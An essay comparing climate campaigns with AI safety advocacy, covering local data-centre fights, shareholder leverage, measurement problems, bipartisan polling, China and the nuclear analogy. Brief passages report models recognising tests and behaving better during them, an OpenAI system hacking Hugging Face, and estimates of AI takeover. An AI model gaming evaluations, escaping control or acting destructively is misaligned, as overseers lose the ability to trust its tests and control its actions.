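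Local opposition to data centres looks a lot like the Sierra Club's coal campaign. Opponents fight one site at a time and win allies who do not share a wider cause. In a CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Utility commissions matter here too. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's commission for the first time since 1996, after electricity bills became an issue. The Climate Emergency Fund, which backed Just Stop Oil, has put half its money into local groups fighting data centres, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*.

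But most of these voters were not trying to make AI safer. In a national survey about people's worries over data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. OpenAI paid for that survey and might prefer an answer that has little to do with AI, but Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger over utility costs and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

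The voters' motives matter because a company could satisfy the voters without changing what it builds. If it paid for its own power supply and used less water, many of its opponents might drop their opposition. Beyond Coal's allies also cared about their bills, but lowering those bills meant closing the coal plant, which was the campaign's goal.

Voters were also much keener to block data centres than to approve planning procedures. Lundry found that restrictions won an average of 81 percent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres, and 79 percent in votes on specific projects. The five measures that set general planning rules without mentioning data centres averaged 51 percent. Five measures is a small sample, but most proposed AI safety laws also set procedures, such as testing and reporting, so campaigners should not assume that opposition to data centres will turn into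 support for these laws.

It is hard to say how much the local fights slow AI development. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. Like the Sierra Club's count of coal plants, this total combines real victories with outcomes that may not last. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. Companies can also build elsewhere. If a developer has proposals in 20 towns and needs only 12 of them, it can lose four votes and still get as much computing power as it planned.

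Closing a coal plant stops its emissions, even if other plants make up some of the difference. Blocking a data centre might delay a dangerous model, but it would also delay harmless uses of AI, and it would not make any model safer. A campaigner who wants a pause could still welcome the delay, but one who wants better testing gains very little, except that politicians learn that voters can be hostile to the industry.

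### If an AI developer sold shares to the public

Transformer names investors, along with customers, workers and voters, as the people with the most power over large corporations. If a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic listed on the stock market, anyone could buy its shares. The company would have to publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and investors could sue if it misled them about those risks. Shareholders could use the same tools as climate investors, for example by proposing a resolution to request a report on safety testing.

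Researchers would also benefit, because they could measure how a new law or court ruling changed the company's share price, as Meng and Rode did for the cap-and-trade bill.

Shareholders may still have little control. At Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, the founders hold shares with ten votes each. Suppose the founders of an AI company own 10 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, and could defeat a resolution on safety even if every other shareholder supported it.

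Exxon had no such protection when Engine No. 1 won seats on its board, mostly by promising better returns. An investor could make a similar financial case for safety at an AI company after an accident that drove customers away. As long as spending less on safety looks profitable, shareholders are more likely to push for cuts, much as Elliott pressed BP to spend less on renewable energy.

A fund that owns shares in the whole market has a better reason to care, because an AI disaster could damage every other company in its portfolio. But it would also profit if AI made those companies more productive, so it might oppose anything that slowed AI development. American fund managers have become more cautious since Republican states sued them over coal. A campaign asking them to help slow a profitable American AI company could expect a similar fight.

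## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

Successful climate campaigns worked partly because of facts about carbon dioxide and the companies that emit it. For example, regulators can measure emissions in tonnes, and a wind farm can replace a coal plant. AI differs on many of these points, so some climate lessons don't apply to it, while a few apply more strongly.

### Months instead of decades

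The Big Ask succeeded quickly by climate standards, but it still took three and a half years to become law. Urgenda took six years to win its case in a final ruling. Eleven years passed between the first petition to the EPA and the first vehicle standards. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a veteran campaigner on inequality and emissions, describes the same contest in AI as in climate, with the public and experts on one side and companies and governments on the other. The campaigner calls that contest slow at best and fears there is no time for it.

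Slow methods therefore lose much of their value with AI. Delay hurt Keystone XL because the pipeline was still the same project ten years later, but if a court takes six years to rule on an AI model, the model will probably no longer be in use.

Building organisations early matters even more for AI than it did for climate. Second Thoughts credits many of the Inflation Reduction Act's better details to groups that had spent years on policy before Congress was ready. Congress may be ready to act on AI sooner, which would give groups less time to prepare. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent by October 2026.

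### Is there a cheaper, safer AI?

Coal lost ground partly because gas, wind and solar became cheaper, so campaigners could ask a utility to make a switch that would save it money. Second Thoughts argues that AI campaigners will probably never get the same help, because safe AI is unlikely to be cheaper than unsafe AI.

Nobody wants to pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes the customer database, so developers can earn money by preventing such failures. But customers mostly reward safety that protects them. A safeguard that stops a model from helping a terrorist design a pathogen is worth nothing to an accountant who uses the model for tax returns, and it may sometimes block a harmless request. The climate lesson therefore holds for everyday reliability but mostly fails for catastrophic risks, where governments will probably have to require safeguards.

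Cheaper safeguards would still make such requirements easier to pass. Second Thoughts gives the example of watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. A legislature can hardly require watermarking until someone has a robust way to do it.

AI safety measures cost very little compared with the many trillions of dollars needed to replace fossil fuels, so voters need not face a charge like the one they rejected in Washington State. But slowing AI down would mean giving up some of its benefits. "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer either," as *Notes from the other existential risk* puts it. Half of Navigator Research's respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. The loss of benefits is a much bigger problem for campaigners who want a pause than for those who want testing.

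### Nothing like a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, and carbon taxes, budgets and cap-and-trade all depend on that. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends cap-and-trade as a model for governing frontier AI, citing a fall of roughly 47 percent in emissions covered by the European Union's scheme.

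A trading scheme needs a unit, and nobody has a unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The obvious substitute is the computing power used to train the model, but a cap on computing power, unlike a cap on carbon, would loosen by itself as researchers found ways to get more from the same amount. If, for illustration, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years developers under a fixed cap could do what would once have taken eight times as much.

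Cap-and-trade is a poor model for AI because it would let the richest developer buy enough permits for one enormous training run, which may be far more dangerous than a thousand small ones that use the same total computing power. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem, because total emissions stay the same even if one company buys every permit. A limit on the size of any single training run might still make sense.

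Misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend, is even harder to measure. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected pollution tests and emitted less during them, but the company's engineers wrote that software deliberately and could remove it.

AI campaigners also have no equivalent of the Sierra Club's count of closed plants, so the warning about funders who want countable results applies even more strongly to AI. The things that are easy to count, such as published reports, are an even worse measure of risk than plant closures were of emissions.

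### A handful of companies

Climate policy has to reach billions of emitters, whereas AI has "a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states that matter", according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. This strengthens the case for campaigns against individual companies. When one oil company cut production, dozens of others could make up the difference, but few companies could take the place of the leading AI developers if they all accepted the same rule.

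Governments also have a chokepoint for AI that they lack for fossil fuels, which dozens of countries produce. That chokepoint is the chips that developers need to train advanced models. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms (Sastry and colleagues, summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

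*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, describes AI as having more diverse actors than climate change. The disagreement is partly about whom to count, because few companies train the leading models but many people adapt and use them. Any advantage of having few developers may also be temporary. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They want societies to prepare for the harms as well. Climate campaigners resisted this kind of preparation for years. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Work on adaptation is still underfunded.

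### Experts on the inside

Insiders at an AI developer can sometimes change the product itself in ways that insiders at an oil company could not. Safety researchers can train an AI model differently or build systems to monitor it. The Environmental Defense Fund could negotiate with Duke Energy, but its staff could not stop coal from releasing carbon dioxide when burned.

How much outside pressure can achieve depends on whether developers lack the knowledge to prevent misalignment or the will to use it. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris used to think that solving misalignment would take fundamental new insights, but now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem. If he is right, developers mainly lack the will, and outside pressure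 could supply it. Otherwise, researchers with access to the newest models may be very hard to replace.

AI insiders are also more candid than oil executives were. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some safety advocates still wrongly treat certain companies as "good guys" when all of them are in the same race. *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, an energy researcher's essay in Resources, gives a reason for caution that does not depend on anyone's character: without federal rules, no single company has an incentive to slow down.

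The concern from USCAP, that insiders may be unable to walk away, applies less to technical research than to lobbying. But a researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. The useful evidence of safety staff's influence is whether a company follows their advice when doing so costs it money.

### What the experts agree on

Climate scientists agree that warming is real but still disagree about its speed and amount, according to *Global warming and artificial intelligence*, a chapter from Cambridge. AI researchers have no such agreement about catastrophic risk. Even those who worry about it estimate its probability very differently. In Dahlgren's examples, the physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies can legally launch superintelligence without prior approval, while Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 percent.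 These estimates are hard to compare, partly because they answer different questions.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman compares the political left's dismissal of AI to climate denial. His example is Noam Chomsky, who argued in 2023 that AI was incapable of real thought. AI has achieved more than skeptics expected. But a capable system is not necessarily uncontrollable, and there is no consensus on whether AI will be, so doubting that risk is unlike denying the consensus on climate change.

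The lack of an agreed standard for reducing AI risk would hurt lawsuits most. The judges in Shell's appeal could not find an agreed percentage by which a single company should cut its emissions, and a judge deciding how far an AI developer must reduce its risks would have even less to go on. Legislation depends less on such agreement, since Congress rejected cap-and-trade despite the scientific consensus on climate change.

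Uncertainty can also be a reason to act. Resources applies the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a strong policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, a 9 percent chance of $20 trillion and a 1 percent chance of $1,000 trillion. The expected loss is $12.7 trillion, of which $10 trillion comes from the least likely outcome. The argument works as well for AI as for climate, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend, because nobody can measure the probability of the worst outcome for AI. If that probability were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss would be about $2.8 trillion.

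### Less divided by party, so far

American voters are much less divided over AI than their politicians were over the climate in 2009. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Four polls from 2026 show how far the agreement extends. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports one by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Fox News (2026) published another. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports the other two, by Navigator Research and the University of Southern California.

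| Source | View | Democrats (percent) | Republicans (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech.co | Companies must test models for safety before release | 72 | 72 |
| Tech.co | Nobody should build AI until people can control it | 84 | 83 |
| Navigator Research | There should be more regulation of AI | 74 | 61 |
| Millman | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86 | 68 |
| Fox News | The US should coordinate with other countries on regulation | about 60 | about 40 |

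The parties agree almost exactly on specific safety measures. They differ by 13 to 18 points on regulation in general, and by about 20 on working with other countries, which a worldwide pause would require.

Voters don't yet consistently favor either party on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant edge for Democrats.

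Agreement between the parties on AI may not last. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's favourability was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* calls the agreement an "unstable equilibrium". It argues that saving the planet was about as universal a cause as anyone could imagine, but became partisan because threatened industries worked to brand it as left-wing and activists took up unrelated causes. It recommends that AI safety groups keep quiet about other issues. That is probably sensible, but USCAP lost even though it had a single cause and courted Republicans for years.

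While voters in both parties want AI safety rules, campaigners have less reason to copy the Inflation Reduction Act's one-party route and more reason to follow the British example of acting while the parties agree. Agreement among voters is not enough by itself, though, since American voters were also less divided than their politicians when cap-and-trade failed.

### China and the factory abroad

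Opponents of climate policy warn that factories will move abroad and take their emissions with them. Governments have partial remedies for this, such as free emissions permits or a charge on the carbon in imported steel. They have no equivalent remedy for a rival's lead in AI, which could bring military power as well as sales.

Voters feel this conflict. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. In the Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same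 about competing with China. The fear of losing to China is therefore less widespread than the fear of losing control of AI, but Trump himself opposes a slowdown because of China.

Rivalry between countries has sometimes helped the climate, because competition to sell solar panels makes clean power cheaper. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's panels. Competition to build more capable AI has no similar side benefit for safety, so rivalry mostly can't be put to good use in the same way.

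*Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI campaigners against dismissing China too early. Many climate campaigners long saw China as undermining climate action, but it now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. The warning is fair, but making solar panels served China's own industry. In an AI slowdown, China and the United States would both have to give something up and check that the other had done so too.

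### Gradual and sudden harm

Every tenth of a degree of warming that governments prevent reduces the damage, so a campaign that gets half of what it wants has still achieved something. *Second Thoughts* argues that most AI harms, such as job losses and automated crime, also grow by degrees. The exception is AI escaping human control, and nobody knows at what point that would happen. A partial success that only delays it is worth much less, unless researchers use the extra time.

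Some writers think people overstate the contrast in speed between climate change and AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and that comparing it to a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The climate can also change abruptly, and *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares forecasts of human-level AI with estimates of when that might happen.

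Waiting for a crisis to force action is a bad plan in both fields, but with AI there is the further danger that the first real crisis may come too late to learn from. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that neither Hurricane Sandy nor the 2022 floods in Pakistan brought change anywhere near the scale of the problem. In AI, after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some people played the incident down as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

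AI may be easier to govern than climate change in one respect, because its harms would come sooner. In *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, Ojanen (2025) compares the two risks on eight attributes and finds that climate change involves a clearer conflict between generations. Under climate policy, people pay now for benefits that will mostly go to others later, while voters who want safer AI could be protecting themselves.

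### Would another comparison fit better?

The differences add up to a strong case against using climate as a model for AI policy. Climate policy could progress slowly because officials could count emissions, cleaner power got cheaper and there was time to correct mistakes. AI campaigners can't rely on any of these conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that AI may need new kinds of institution. *Against most AI risk analogies* objects more broadly to arguing by comparison. It lists writers who have likened AI to an engineered virus, a corporation and the Terminator, and these comparisons are unlikely to all be good guides.

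Second Thoughts makes the best case for keeping the climate comparison, and its argument is mostly political. Both problems produce many different harms from one source, and governments need skilled agencies to deal with them. Elegant climate policies such as carbon pricing often lost to a messy mix of standards, subsidies and mandates, and AI laws may go the same way. These similarities don't depend on the physical effects of carbon. The essay's advice to be patient holds up less well, because it assumed in 2023 that the really serious risks were some way off, whereas Resources, writing in 2026, takes seriously warnings of catastrophe within several years.

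Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely than climate change does in terms of rivalry, sudden harm and control of a physical ingredient. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works comparing nuclear weapons and AI, reports that many researchers see chips as the equivalent of uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without building a factory. Hiroshima also gave governments a shared view of the danger of nuclear weapons, and they do not yet have one for AI. Despite that shared view, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. According to Hatz's summary of their work, Boudreaux and colleagues think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and had an interest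 in limiting everyone else.

Biotechnology resembles AI in one important way, because a leaked model, like an escaped virus, may be impossible to recall. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects that a pathogen can only attack bodies, which scientists have studied for a long time, while AI could also attack computer systems and political institutions.

For testing and licensing, nuclear power may be a more useful comparison for AI than climate. Nuclear regulators expect a company to show in advance that it has kept certain risks below a set limit, and some researchers want the same rule for AI developers. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps when outsiders can't measure the danger well. But regulators would still need tests they could trust.
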